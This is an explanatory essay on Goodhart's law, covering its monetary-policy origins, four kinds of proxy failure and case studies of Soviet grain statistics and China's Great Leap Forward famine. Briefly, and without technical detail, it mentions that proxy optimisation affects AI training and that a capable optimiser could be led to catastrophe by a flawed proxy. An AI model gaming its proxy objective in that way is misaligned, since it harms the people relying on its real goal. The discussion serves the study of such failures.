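# Goodhart's law in agriculture, city planning and recommendation feeds: what happens when a narrow measure is maximised

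## Goodhart's law: how a useful measure fails once it becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a reliable guide to what people want once they target the measure itself. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who noticed the pattern in monetary policy in the 1970s. Researchers have since described it in schools, wars, businesses and the training of AI systems.

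*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) illustrates the problem with a classroom. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students now have a reason to ask questions even if they don't want the answers, including questions that interfere with everyone else's learning.

The goal in this example is learning, which is what the people concerned actually want. The number of questions is a proxy, a quantity the teacher uses in place of learning because it is much easier to count. It is a decent proxy while the teacher only watches it, and it becomes a target once the grade depends on it. Optimisation pressure is how hard anyone searches for, or selects, whatever scores high on the proxy. The pressure is low if questions make up 2% of the grade and high if they make up half. The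 teacher's original observation and the counts were correct, but the number became a poor measure of learning because of how people used it.

### Where the law comes from

The original case of Goodhart's law was an equation that later stopped working. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked Goodhart, then one of its economists, to find out whether incomes and interest rates predict how much money people hold. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that they seemed to. The relationship looked quite stable, both for a narrow measure of money, M1, and for a broader one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank used this result as one argument for scrapping its direct limits on bank lending, since it implied that interest rates alone should be able to control the growth of money.

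The new policy began in 1971. Over the next two years broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation failed within a couple of years of Goodhart estimating it. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the change of rules. Banks were now free to compete, and they bid so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it.

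Equations of this sort became unreliable in most developed economies in those years, but the worst breakdown was almost always in the equation for the monetary total that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In Britain the M1 equation kept working. Goodhart turned this pattern into what the memoir calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference in Sydney. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry by Goodhart, gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes.

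According to the entry, the remark rested on "just some limited empirical observation", from years that also had an oil shock and a property crash. Later work gave it some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports a study by Andersen of several developed economies, which found that in each country the total that policy targeted behaved differently from the totals it did not target.

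Economists often mention the law together with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that people behave differently when policy changes, so equations fitted to their old behaviour no longer hold. Goodhart considers his law somewhat more general because it also covers the people who set the target. Officials who have announced a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or do nothing when they suspect that someone is manipulating the figures.

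Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, seems to have had the idea first. Campbell's paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) goes back to a talk in Hungary in May 1974, the year before the Sydney conference. Campbell's argument, now known as Campbell's law, is that the more people use a social indicator such as a crime rate or test score to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

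One of Campbell's examples came from research by Jerome Skolnick on American police departments, whose superiors judged them by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, which improved the department's figures. Skolnick believed many of those confessions were false. The practice distorted both the share of crimes recorded as solved and the sentences burglars received.

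The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart or Campbell, wrote the sentence most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Keith Hoskin had published a very similar sentence the year before. Strathern had examinations in mind, where the more everyone expects good results, the less the results help to tell students apart.

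The famous wordings are too strong if taken literally. *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, an essay on the law's many versions, reports a counter-example from the economics writer Noah Smith. Populations that wash their hands more have less communicable disease. Governments acted on this regularity, with rules for kitchen staff and lessons in schools, and it still holds. This is likely because washing hands prevents infection and the pressure was mostly on the washing itself. If governments had paid restaurants for each hand-wash recorded in a logbook, the logbooks would probably have become worthless. The words "tend to" in Goodhart's version therefore matter, and it helps to know what makes the tendency strong.

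### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted those circumstances into four kinds. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical link between a proxy and the optimiser's goal. In their basic set-up, a regulator wants a high value of the goal, G, but can see only the proxy, M, and so accepts every option whose M reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold is the simplest form of optimisation pressure.

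Regressional failure comes from noise. No proxy matches its goal exactly, so picking the highest scores selects partly for the goal and partly for luck or error. For example, tall people are better at basketball on average, but among very tall people, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most basic failure and an unavoidable one, because any inexact proxy will produce it.

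Extremal failure happens when maximising a proxy takes it beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed its makers designed it for. A town that has learned from ordinary gales how much damage to expect at each reading will then be unprepared for a storm that produces a reading near the top of the scale. Formulas can fail in the same way even when the instruments are accurate. A straight line may fit a gentle curve well over a short stretch but miss it badly further out, where terms in the curve's equation that were too small to notice begin to dominate.

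In causal failure, somebody acts on the proxy, or on something connected with it, and the action breaks the proxy's link with the goal. A teacher who alters the marks in the grade book raises the class average, but no student has learned anything. Such cases usually happen because somebody mistook a correlation for a cause. But Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a regulator who understands the situation perfectly can run into the problem too. If an engineer uses a map of wind speeds to site a great many windmills, the windmills will change the wind and the map will no longer be right. Someone who only chooses among existing options doesn't face this problem, because choosing doesn't change the causes.

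Adversarial failure requires a second party with different aims. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to kill for the reward, and the scheme left more cobras than before. A reward isn't necessary. The second party only needs to know which number the regulator will look at and be able to make high numbers coincide with what it wants.

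A single case can belong to several of these categories. The cobra breeders also caused a causal failure, because they raised the count of dead snakes in a way that did nothing to make the country safer. Manheim has suggested that failures involving several parties are generally the same failures that occur with a single party, brought on by conflicting goals or poor coordination. If so, a failure can be called adversarial because of who caused it and also belong to another category that describes how the measure failed.

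*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, raises a sharper objection about noise. It argues that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law. If seven-foot players are on average better than shorter ones, height was an imperfect guide before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a guide at the top of the range. The reply concedes that the correlation usually weakens if one looks only at very tall people. A small calculation shows how far the objection holds.

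### What noise costs, and what it takes to do harm

Suppose every option has a true value G, and the proxy adds an independent error X, so that the measured score is M = G + X. Both G and X follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an option scores 4, how much of that score is true value?

G and X have the same distribution, and the score gives only their sum, so on average each accounts for half of a score of 4. In symbols, E(G | M = 4) = 2.

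Anyone who took the score of 4 at face value will on average get only 2, but the option is still a good find. Only about one option in 430 scores 4 or higher. The average option is worth 0, while the true value of this one is distributed around 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the chance that it is worse than average is roughly 0.2%. An option scoring 6 would have an expected value of 3, so it is still sensible to choose the highest score on offer, but to plan on getting half of it.

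*Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the physics and economics of AI, gives the general rule that the real gain is ρ² times the gain in the proxy, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. In the example, ρ² is one half. With a correlation of 0.9, the real gain would be 81% of the apparent gain, and with a correlation of 0.5 it would be only a quarter.

Searching through more options doesn't change that share. The best score among N options grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln N, so going from 100 options to 10,000 raises it by about 40%. The real gain also rises by about 40%, as does the gap between the score and the real gain. That gap can grow without limit even as the real gain keeps increasing.

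So the objection is largely right that noise of this kind leads to disappointment rather than disaster. For the goal to fall as the score rises, another condition must hold. One possibility is that very large errors are more common than very large true values, so the highest scores consist almost entirely of error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how further optimisation then becomes useless and, if the imbalance is bad enough, harmful.

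Raising the proxy may also take time, land or money away from some neglected part of the goal. In the classroom, pointless questions take up time the teacher would have used to explain something. The relationship between proxy and goal may reverse outside the familiar range. Somebody may also raise the score by means that are harmful in themselves, as the cobra breeders did. Even a plain shortfall can hurt people if somebody has already spent the expected 4 by the time it turns out to be a 2.

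The harm from maximising a proxy depends on how hard it is optimised as well as on how flawed it is. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a proxy which helps an optimiser of limited ability can lead a sufficiently capable one to catastrophe. A good correlation in ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will work as a target, because the data come from a time when nobody was trying to maximise it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of AI risk, recommends testing a proxy under the pressure it will actually face. It also warns against assuming that every proxy turns harmful, or that more optimisation always makes things worse.

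### Three questions to ask of any target

The four kinds describe mechanisms, which are often hard to establish in a real case. For a grain harvest, a car park or a news feed, it is easier to ask whether the proxy was measured accurately, what it left out and whose goal it served.

A measurement is true if the reported figure matches what it is supposed to count. It may not match because somebody lied, an instrument misread, or officials kept an old name for a quantity they now count differently. An independent count can settle whether the figure is correct.

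Recounting does not help if the problem is something the proxy leaves out. The figure may be accurate, and raising it may still harm people in a way that nobody was measuring. To discover the harm, someone has to think of what is missing and then measure it.

Manheim and Garrabrant define the goal as whatever the optimiser intends, so a target that works exactly as its owner hoped counts as a success even if it harms everyone else. Asking whose goal the proxy served lets us count such cases as failures. Even when everyone means well, there may be no single goal. Manheim's example is education, which might aim at academic achievement, a satisfying life, fitness for the job market, curiosity or informed citizens. These aims often conflict, and there may be no single measure that rises with all of them.

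An experiment that Campbell describes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* shows why it is useful to ask all three questions. In Texarkana, in the United States, contractors gave extra lessons to children who had fallen behind at school, and their pay depended on how much each child's test scores rose. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had been teaching the answers to items on the final test.

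This worked without anyone falsifying marks, because each score was an accurate count of correct answers but a misleading measure of what the child knew. The test covered only part of the subject, which did little harm while teachers were covering all of it, but a great deal once the contractors were covering only the test items. The contractors could argue that they had met the agreed goal, which was by definition a higher score on that one test.

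## Soviet grain statistics: counting the crop before it was harvested

From 1933 until after Stalin's death in 1953, official Soviet harvest figures included some or all of the grain lost between field and barn. Officials also used estimates of the standing crop when deciding how much grain each farm had to hand over to the state.

The biological yield is the crop standing in the field just before harvest, and the barn yield is the grain a farm actually has after threshing. The barn yield is smaller because some ripe grain falls to the ground, some is lost from carts on the way to the threshing floor, and some stays in the stubble and straw. According to *The Years of Hunger* (Davies and Wheatcroft, 2004), a history of Soviet farming in the early 1930s, the barn yield was normally 20–30% below the biological yield. The difference mattered for procurement, the compulsory delivery of grain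 to the state at very low prices, because a farm could deliver only the grain it had in the barn.

### How officials measured a standing crop

In December 1932 the government set up a Central State Commission to determine yields. Its head, Osinsky, also ran the central statistical agency. To bypass local officials, who had reasons to distort the figures, the commission built a separate network of 282 inter-district offices and more than 10,000 observation points.

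Soviet inspectors laid wooden frames enclosing one square metre on the ripe crop at several places in a field. They cut the ears inside each frame with a sickle, separated the grain by hand and weighed it. An average of 100 grams per frame meant a yield of one tonne per hectare, or 10 centners in the unit the statisticians used. This method lost hardly any grain, so it measured close to the most a field could give.

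In *Organization of Grain Harvest Statistics in Siberia in 1930s*, Il'inykh (2022) argues from archival records that the frames were only a check, though historians have usually treated them as the core of the new method. In West Siberia in 1933, inspectors used them on 550 collective farms, about 5% of the total, and only for the two main grains. Officials needed a figure for every farm and district, and mostly got it by looking at the field and guessing.

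At first the commission allowed for some losses. Its deputy head, Bryukhanov, explained in September 1933 that it was deducting only about 10% because it could not accept losses from mismanagement or sabotage as normal.

Sources disagree about when this allowance ended. Tony Cliff, a Marxist critic of the Soviet Union writing in 1964, gives 1937, while Tauger, in *The 1932 Harvest and the Famine of 1933*, gives 1939. Il'inykh's account resolves most of the disagreement by showing that the rule changed several times. From 1934 the commission deducted only losses it considered technically unavoidable, 3–4% for fields cut by combine harvester and 7–8% for those cut by simpler reaping machines. In December 1935 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, condemned even this deduction as unscientific and said it made harvests look too small.

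Statisticians then took the threshed grain and added any losses that had been of use to someone, such as grain that animals ate in the stubble or that people stole. The government closed the commission in March 1937, which may explain Cliff's date. On 9 June 1939 it ordered statisticians to add all losses, including grain that had fallen on the ground. So 1939 is the right date for when the recorded harvest became fully biological, though the original 10% allowance had shrunk by 1934. In December 1942 the leadership banned the collection of data on what collective farms had threshed, on the grounds that such data distorted the true state of yields.

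### What the levy took

Suppose a farm has 100 tonnes of grain standing in its fields and loses 25 tonnes during the harvest, so 75 reach the barn. The state deducts 10% from the standing crop and records 90 tonnes. If the levy is one third of the recorded crop, the farm must deliver 30 tonnes, which is 40% of its harvested grain. A levy of one third of the harvested grain would take 25 tonnes. The farm therefore keeps 45 tonnes instead of 50 for food, seed and animals.

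In general, the share of real grain that the state takes is

r × (1 − d) / (1 − L),

where r is the official levy rate, d is the allowance for losses and L is the share of the crop that the farm actually loses. With no allowance at all, as from 1939, the same levy takes 44% of the real grain. If the allowance is 10% but a bad autumn pushes losses up to 40%, it takes half.

Losses varied a great deal. At one Siberian state farm in 1932, according to Il'inykh, threshing yielded 6.3 centners per hectare before the snow came in mid-October and 3.6 by late December. A fixed allowance for losses is hardest on the farms that have just had the worst harvest season.

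Tauger estimates that the method overstated the harvest by at least 15%, because it allowed for losses of up to 10% when average losses were at least 25%. In the example, the gap between 90 and 75 is 15% of the standing crop, or 20% of the grain in the barn.

Real quotas were not fixed at a third. Farms with high yields got bigger quotas, and farms that met them often got a second demand. But the national totals show a similar effect. The state collected 22.7 million tonnes from the 1933 harvest, about 25% of the official total of 89.8 million. Davies and Wheatcroft think the real harvest was between 70 and 77 million tonnes, which would make the state's share roughly 30–32%.

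### The gap that Osinsky published

The government was open about the discrepancy at first. Osinsky described it in the newspaper *Izvestia* in September 1933, and the Manchester Guardian's *Russia's Harvest*, reprinted in a New Zealand newspaper in 1934, reported the details abroad. For winter wheat in four regions, the commission estimated 11.8 centners per hectare, but the farms threshed 7.4, or 37% less. Osinsky wrote that in most cases the threshed yield was 30, 40 or 50% below the estimated biological yield.

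Some of that gap was probably grain that people had stolen, hidden or fed to animals without recording it, so 37% is not an exact measure of the overstatement. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with an allowance of 10%.

Osinsky nevertheless ruled out the barn yield as the official measure, because using it would mean accepting "outrageous and inadmissibly high losses" as normal. This confuses a target with a measurement, since refusing to tolerate losses does not bring back the lost grain. The commission's representative in the Urals went further and dismissed the threshing figures as an attempt by kulaks (the party's word for better-off peasants it treated as enemies) to deceive the state. Osinsky called this idea "very sharp but correct".

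### Why officials preferred the larger figure

The state had some respectable reasons to estimate crops in the field. It set quotas before and during the harvest, when it did not yet have a figure for the grain in the barn. Officials also suspected farms of hiding grain, and Il'inykh thinks they were largely right, since a farm that reported a low yield had a better chance of keeping enough to eat and sow. Tauger suggests that the government may have wanted more complete information after the chaos of 1932. A levy on the standing crop also gives farms a reason to harvest carefully, because grain lost in the harvest doesn't reduce what they owe.

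Political pressure mostly pushed the estimates up, although nothing in this system required them to be too high. On 20 June 1933, while the commission's regional representatives were meeting, *Pravda* printed a telegram from Stalin and Molotov, the head of government, on its front page. They accused the managers of state farms near Odessa of deliberately lowering their harvest estimates, and ordered local leaders to prosecute the culprits as thieves of state property, a crime that could carry the death penalty.

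District leaders also had reason to fear exaggerating the harvest, because an impossible quota could leave their district without food or seed and expose them to a charge of sabotage. Il'inykh argues that in practice they often chose between a large upward correction and a more modest one. Of the 73 district land offices in West Siberia that reported on 1 August 1933, 61 had raised the farms' estimates, three had lowered them and nine had left them unchanged.

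Two weeks later the region's farms expected 7.5 centners per hectare. Village councils and the state's tractor stations raised this to 8.3, district offices to 9.1 and the commission's regional body to 9.9. The central commission settled on 9.8. The weather then turned bad. Robert Eikhe, the regional party leader, asked Molotov for 9.3. He admitted that this was the most the region could have harvested and that its farming officials thought even that too high. The final figure was 9.4. Threshing gave 7.7, closest to the farms' original estimate, although the crop may well have been better before the weather changed.

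Full barn records came from the annual reports that farms prepared long after procurement was over. Tauger (2001) points out in *Natural Disaster and Human Actions in the Soviet Famine of 1931-1933* that farms could not use these reports to demand lower quotas, and that officials considered them reliable for that reason. This fits Goodhart's law, since people have much less reason to falsify a number once the decision it might have influenced has been made. However, the reports Tauger found for 1932 cover only about 40% of collective farms.

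### Goodhart's law or a pretext for taking grain?

Farms and officials behaved much as Goodhart's law predicts. Once yields affected quotas, farms had a reason to report low and the offices above them had a reason to correct upwards, so the final number depended on bargaining as well as on the size of the crop. Manheim and Garrabrant call this adversarial failure, with each side expecting the other to cheat.

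Goodhart's law does not explain why the Soviet government chose this measure. The Bank of England wanted Goodhart's money equation to keep working, whereas Soviet leaders had evidence that their harvest figure was wrong and made it less accurate. Davies and Wheatcroft describe how, each year, the authorities used very high estimates while collecting grain, to justify the collection plan, then cut them so that the next harvest would not look bad by comparison. In 1933 they used a figure of 100 million tonnes during collections and cut it to 89.8 million in October. Il'inykh links the 1939 rule to a decision to take more from collective farms as the country prepared for war.

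Soviet statisticians could not account for all the grain in the published 1933 total either. In their unpublished calculations of where it had gone, they had to subtract various losses and an item whose Russian name means roughly "not tied in". After these subtractions, one calculation came to only 73.2 million tonnes.

Harvest estimates were also inflated before the biological yield was introduced. In *A Re-evaluation of Soviet Agricultural Production in the 1920s and 1930s*, Wheatcroft (1981) writes that planners had been pushing the estimates up since the 1920s, and that in 1929 they needed a higher figure to justify larger procurements. Osinsky complained in 1932 that officials were replacing results with planned figures, and for a while he seemed to be getting more objective estimates, until Stalin and Molotov intervened. Wheatcroft therefore sees the biological yield as "a method of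 continuing a distortion already present". In *Soviet Statistics under Stalinism*, Wheatcroft (2019) argues that the attempt at reform failed because the government was covering up the famine of 1932–33, which preceded most use of the biological yield.

On this evidence, Goodhart's law explains the bargaining over estimates better than it explains the choice of method. The biological yield was a real quantity, unlike the yields that Chinese officials later invented during the Great Leap Forward, but it overstated the harvest. It suited leaders who wanted more grain for the state and proof that collective farming worked, though it was a bad guide to how much food the villages had left.

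### The correction

Foreign observers doubted the figures from the start. The Manchester Guardian asked why the Soviet Union was still rationing bread after a harvest of 90 million tonnes, with little grain going abroad. It claimed the country had needed no rationing between 1925 and 1930, on harvests of about 75 million tonnes. The question was fair, though the claim was not quite right, since the grain crisis of the late 1920s had already led the government to ration food in towns, as Tauger notes. *Soviet Agricultural Reorganization and the Bread-Grain Situation*, a 1937 study from Stanford's Food Research Institute, also concluded that the reorganisation of farming had done little to increase grain production.

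According to Wheatcroft's 1981 paper, all the major Western experts refused to believe the sharp growth in crop production that the official series showed after 1933, but they had trouble saying what the true figures were. The American economists D. Gale Johnson and Arcadius Kahan cut the official grain figures in their own index, published in 1959, based on an obscure Soviet hint and a general belief among specialists that a cut was necessary.

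The Soviet leadership kept using the inflated figures until Stalin's death. In October 1952 Georgy Malenkov told a party congress that the country had harvested 130 million tonnes and had solved its grain problem for good. In August 1953, after Stalin had died and Malenkov had become head of government, he called for an end to judging farms by "apparent yields" in a speech available in English as *USSR has the hydrogen bomb* (1953). He said that the country could be rich only in crops stored in barns.

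In 1953 the Soviet leadership disowned the method of counting the crop before it was harvested, but the public correction took several more years. Zelenin (2012) recounts in *N.S. Khrushchev’s Agrarian Policy and Agriculture in the USSR* that Nikita Khrushchev, the new party leader, had the statistical office start publishing actual grain yields in the late 1950s. In December 1958 Khrushchev gave the average barn harvest for 1949–53 as 4,942 million poods, or about 81 million tonnes.

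Wheatcroft notes that the Soviet side had by then accepted that biological yields distorted the figures from 1933 to the early 1950s. But the statisticians corrected only those years. They left the figures for 1932 and earlier alone, because officially these had always been barn harvests. Davies and Wheatcroft show that they were inflated too:

| Grain harvest, million tonnes | 1932 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|
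| Official figures of the 1930s | 69.8 | 89.8 |
| Revised Soviet figures | 69.8 | 68.4 |
| Estimate by Davies and Wheatcroft | 55–60 | 70–77 |

The revised figures make the harvest of 1933 look slightly worse than that of 1932, when it was in fact much better.

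## China's Great Leap Forward: invented grain yields and the killing of sparrows

In 1958, five years after Moscow gave up estimating harvests from grain weighed in the fields, Chinese officials began to report yields that no field had ever produced. The government demanded grain from the villages as if those harvests existed. The famine that followed, from 1959 to 1961, killed more people than any other in history. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, cite estimates of 16.5 million deaths by the demographer Ansley Coale, 30 million by Judith Banister and 45 million by the historian Frank Dikötter.

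The famine grew out of the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to make China an industrial power within a few years. Mao Zedong, chairman of the ruling Communist Party, had declared in November 1957 that the country would overtake Britain in fifteen years. New factory workers needed grain, and China exported grain to pay for machinery. All this grain had to come from collective farms, which could legally sell only to the state. The goal was enough food for everyone plus a surplus for industry, and the proxy was the yield, the grain harvested per unit of land.

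### The contest for the highest yield

*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) follows the contest over claimed grain yields from its first days. On 8 June 1958 village officials in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of 15 tonnes per hectare. Three days later the highest claim was 18 tonnes. Hubei claimed 33 tonnes on 18 June, Hebei 38 at the end of the month and Qinghai 64 in September. The highest claim for rice rose from 25 tonnes in Fujian on 12 July to 453 in Guangdong on 5 September. People called these claims "sputniks", after the Soviet satellite.

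China actually harvested about 200 million tonnes of grain that year from 128 million hectares, or 1.6 tonnes per hectare. A rice yield of 453 tonnes per hectare would mean 45 kilograms of grain from every square metre.

Officials had good reason to exaggerate their yields. In early 1958 Mao forced Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who led economic planning, to confess to excessive caution. The party removed Pan Fusheng, the cautious leader of Henan, and promoted Ke Qingshi, a strong supporter of Mao, to the Politburo. Mao also encouraged provinces, counties and townships to compete with one another. An official's standing depended on how the local yield compared with the neighbours', and each false record raised the figure everyone else had to beat. An official who honestly reported 1.6 tonnes would have looked like a failure or an opponent of Mao.

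The false reports were partly a response to yield targets set by the central government. From 1958 it gave most counties a target that depended on their location, and all the targets seem to have been unrealistically high. Liu and Zhou (2022), in *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine*, used the geographical boundaries between targets to separate their effect from other local differences. They estimate that a target one standard deviation higher led to more procurement and to 18 more deaths per 1,000 people in 1960.

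Fan and colleagues compare what 22 provinces reported for 1958 with the output that officials worked out later. Every province had exaggerated. These five show the range:

| Province | Reported harvest, million tonnes | Real harvest, million tonnes | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shandong | 50.0 | 12.3 | 307.8% |
| Henan | 35.1 | 12.7 | 177.5% |
| Sichuan | 45.0 | 22.5 | 100.4% |
| Hunan | 45.0 | 24.6 | 83.3% |
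| Jilin | 6.0 | 5.3 | 13.4% |

The leaders in Beijing knew that the reports were too high. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier for agriculture, told Mao that the harvest was 425 million tonnes after allowing for exaggeration, and at worst 375 million. Even the lower figure was nearly double the real harvest.

Discounting the reports more heavily would not have solved the problem, because the provinces had exaggerated by different amounts. If Beijing had halved every reported figure, it would still have credited Shandong with twice its real harvest, but would have credited Jilin with little more than half of what it grew. Even the provinces' ranking was wrong, since Shandong reported the largest harvest in the table but actually harvested about half as much as Sichuan or Hunan.

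### From false reports to smaller harvests

The reports did so much damage because of how the state set delivery quotas. From 1955 to 1957, it had fixed each area's quota for three years at a time, in proportion to a normal yield calculated from earlier harvests. Farms that grew more than normal did not have to deliver more. In 1958, according to Fan and colleagues, the government began to base quotas on its estimate of the coming harvest. That same year, the estimates stopped matching what farms were growing.

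The imaginary surplus also led China to plant less grain. Mao and other senior leaders worried about what to do with so much grain, and in 1958 Mao proposed sowing less of it to rest the soil. The area under grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 116 million in 1959. Meanwhile, some 41 million people, about a fifth of the agricultural workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958, many of them to make iron and steel.

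In 1959 the harvest fell by 15%, and the state's procurement of grain rose by at least a tenth. Exports rose too:

| | Net grain exports, million tonnes | Deaths above the normal level, million |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 1.9 | – |
| 1958 | 2.7 | about 1 |
| 1959 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 1960 | 2.7 | 10.1 |
| 1961 | –4.5 (net imports) | 2.1 |

The death figures are Fan and colleagues' own, and their total is near the low end of the range, but the timing of the deaths matters more here than the number. China exported more grain in 1959 than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. In *Grain Exports and the Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Kasahara and Li (2017) used county records to separate the effect of exports from other causes and found that exports made the famine worse.

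Hunger then cut the next harvest. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, estimate that 51.7% of the collapse in grain output came from excessive procurement, which left peasants too weak to work the fields properly. They attribute another 28.6% to moving labour and other resources out of farming and 17.5% to the radicalism that went with communal dining halls. Bad weather accounts for only 16.2%, although the official explanation was three years of natural disasters. Greater use of modern inputs offset 15.8% of the decline.

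The effect of the false reports was cumulative. Inflated yields led to larger levies, which left villagers underfed, and underfed villagers grew less grain. An honest report the next time might have stopped this process, but in 1959 officials went on reporting high yields.

Very little could contradict the invented yields. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal a shortage. Newspapers were publishing claims of record harvests, known as "sputniks", and local officials staged what central leaders saw on visits to the countryside. The national statistical bureau had no field offices and depended on local bureaus, which local leaders controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders and to keep the true figures in case Beijing ever asked for them.

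### What Beijing and the provinces did about hunger

Fan and colleagues tried to find out which officials knew about the famine, and when, by looking at what each level of government did with grain. The central government decided how much grain each province sent to other provinces or abroad. From 1958, provincial governments decided how much of the grain they collected to sell back to peasants who were short of food. If the central government knew which provinces were starving, it should have taken less from them, and if provincial leaders knew, they should have sold more back.

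The economists tested this with records from 1954 to 1966. For each year they estimated how strongly grain movements followed the severity of the famine across provinces, after allowing for lasting differences between provinces and for changes that affected the whole country. They measured severity in four ways: by the fall in the harvest, by death rates, by the number of survivors born in each year, and by child deaths that women recalled in a survey in 1988. The results for the first measure are the easiest to read. They show how many tonnes moved for each 100 tonnes by which a province's harvest fell below its average for 1955–57:

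| | 1954 | 1956 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in grain leaving the province | –28 | –29 | +4 | –4 | –12 |
| Change in grain sold back to peasants | +22 | +26 | +15 | +11 | +5 |

In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined crops along the great rivers, Beijing took much less grain from the affected provinces. Its response in 1959 and 1960 was too small to distinguish from zero, and it reacted again only in 1961. Provinces, however, were already selling back more grain in 1959. This result is statistically significant in seven of the eight versions of the calculation, though only weakly in one of the seven.

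Provincial officials apparently knew that people were hungry and secretly helped them a little. Li Xiannian, a vice premier at the time, later said that these officials commonly took grain from state granaries without telling Beijing. This made the figures for stored grain false as well. According to *Great Chinese Famine*, an encyclopedia article, Beijing expected its granaries to hold 25 million tonnes in 1960, but they held about 6.4 million.

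Other results in the study are harder to interpret. On the three measures that use deaths or births, the provinces that suffered most in 1959 sent out more grain than usual. Fan and colleagues take this as a sign of Beijing's ignorance, but the removal of grain may itself have caused the deaths. New rules from 1958 also based the amount each province owed or received on 1957 levels, so transfers might not have responded even if Beijing had known more.

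The method also assumes that leaders would have relieved a famine they knew about, but a government that knew and did not care would have left the same record of grain transfers.

### Rigid quotas

Meng and colleagues blame the slowness of the system more than lies. They calculate that after the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed 804 to stay alive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy growth in children. If these figures are roughly right, the villages as a whole had enough food, and millions starved because it was in the wrong places.

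Regions that grew more grain per person had higher death rates, but only in the famine years. Meng and colleagues explain this pattern with an imaginary country that has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tonnes of food. In a normal year, region A grows 250 tonnes and region B grows 170. One year in five, both lose a fifth of their crop, so A grows 200 tonnes and B grows 136.

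The government wants everyone to eat equally, but must fix its quotas before it knows the harvest. It expects an average of 240 tonnes from A and 163 from B, or about 134 for each of the three places. It therefore takes 106 tonnes from A and 29 from B every year. In a normal year this leaves A with 144 and B with 141. In a bad year A keeps only 94 tonnes, less than it needs, while B keeps 107 and the city still gets 134. People starve in A, the most fertile region, although the country has grown 336 tonnes, enough to feed everyone.

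China's grain quotas could be out of date even when nobody lied about yields. According to Meng and colleagues, officials often needed more than a year to verify a harvest, so quotas were based on crops from two or more years earlier. The researchers estimate that rigid quotas account for 32–43% of the famine deaths, based on the gap between expected and actual harvests in each province.

False reports make the same mechanism worse. If the government in the example believed both regions grew 10% more than they did, it would take about 116 tonnes from A and 32 from B, and in a bad year A would keep 84 tonnes instead of 94. Meng and colleagues accept that exaggeration and rigidity could have worked together, but they also point out that a fixed quota gives local leaders less reason to misreport. Before the Great Leap, those leaders had often reported too little, as Soviet farms did.

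The two groups of economists disagree most about whether the system could adjust at all. Fan and colleagues point to Hubei, where the state cut procurement from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes after the flood of 1954 and sent in grain. Meng and colleagues cite evidence that relief that year was not proportional to the losses. Both accounts may be true. The central government could learn of a flood on the Yangtze without relying on reported yields, but it had no such independent sign of the poor harvest of 1959.

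Officials' ambition also contributed to the famine. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, studied officials' career incentives and found that political radicalism raised grain procurement and accounts for about 16% of famine deaths. This share and the one for rigid quotas come from different calculations and may overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

### Did Mao know?

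In *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, the historian Dikötter argues that Mao received many reports about the countryside, some handwritten, knew about the horror and still pushed for more grain. He does not believe that the leadership was deceived. At a secret meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, Mao told the party to procure up to a third of all the grain.

That order alone doesn't show that Mao knew people would starve. Procurement had been close to 30% of the harvest before the Great Leap, and four months earlier Tan had guaranteed a harvest of at least 375 million tonnes. Taking a third of that would have left 250 million tonnes, more than the country actually grew. The reports of hunger are stronger evidence, and Fan and colleagues concede that a few reached Beijing in 1959. The central government told those provinces to find their own solutions. Some months later the provinces replied that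 the problem was under control, but it had become worse.

Fan and colleagues argue that Mao did not know how bad the famine was. Peasants were the party's main supporters, and Mao knew that famines had helped to bring down Chinese dynasties. In Xinyang prefecture, Henan, at least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 while local leaders hid the disaster, and Mao learned of it only in October 1960. He then sent colleagues to investigate and asked bodyguards to visit their home villages and report what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the second most senior leader, spent two months in Hunan in early 1961 before he grasped how false the reported yields had been. The government then imported grain and reduced procurement.

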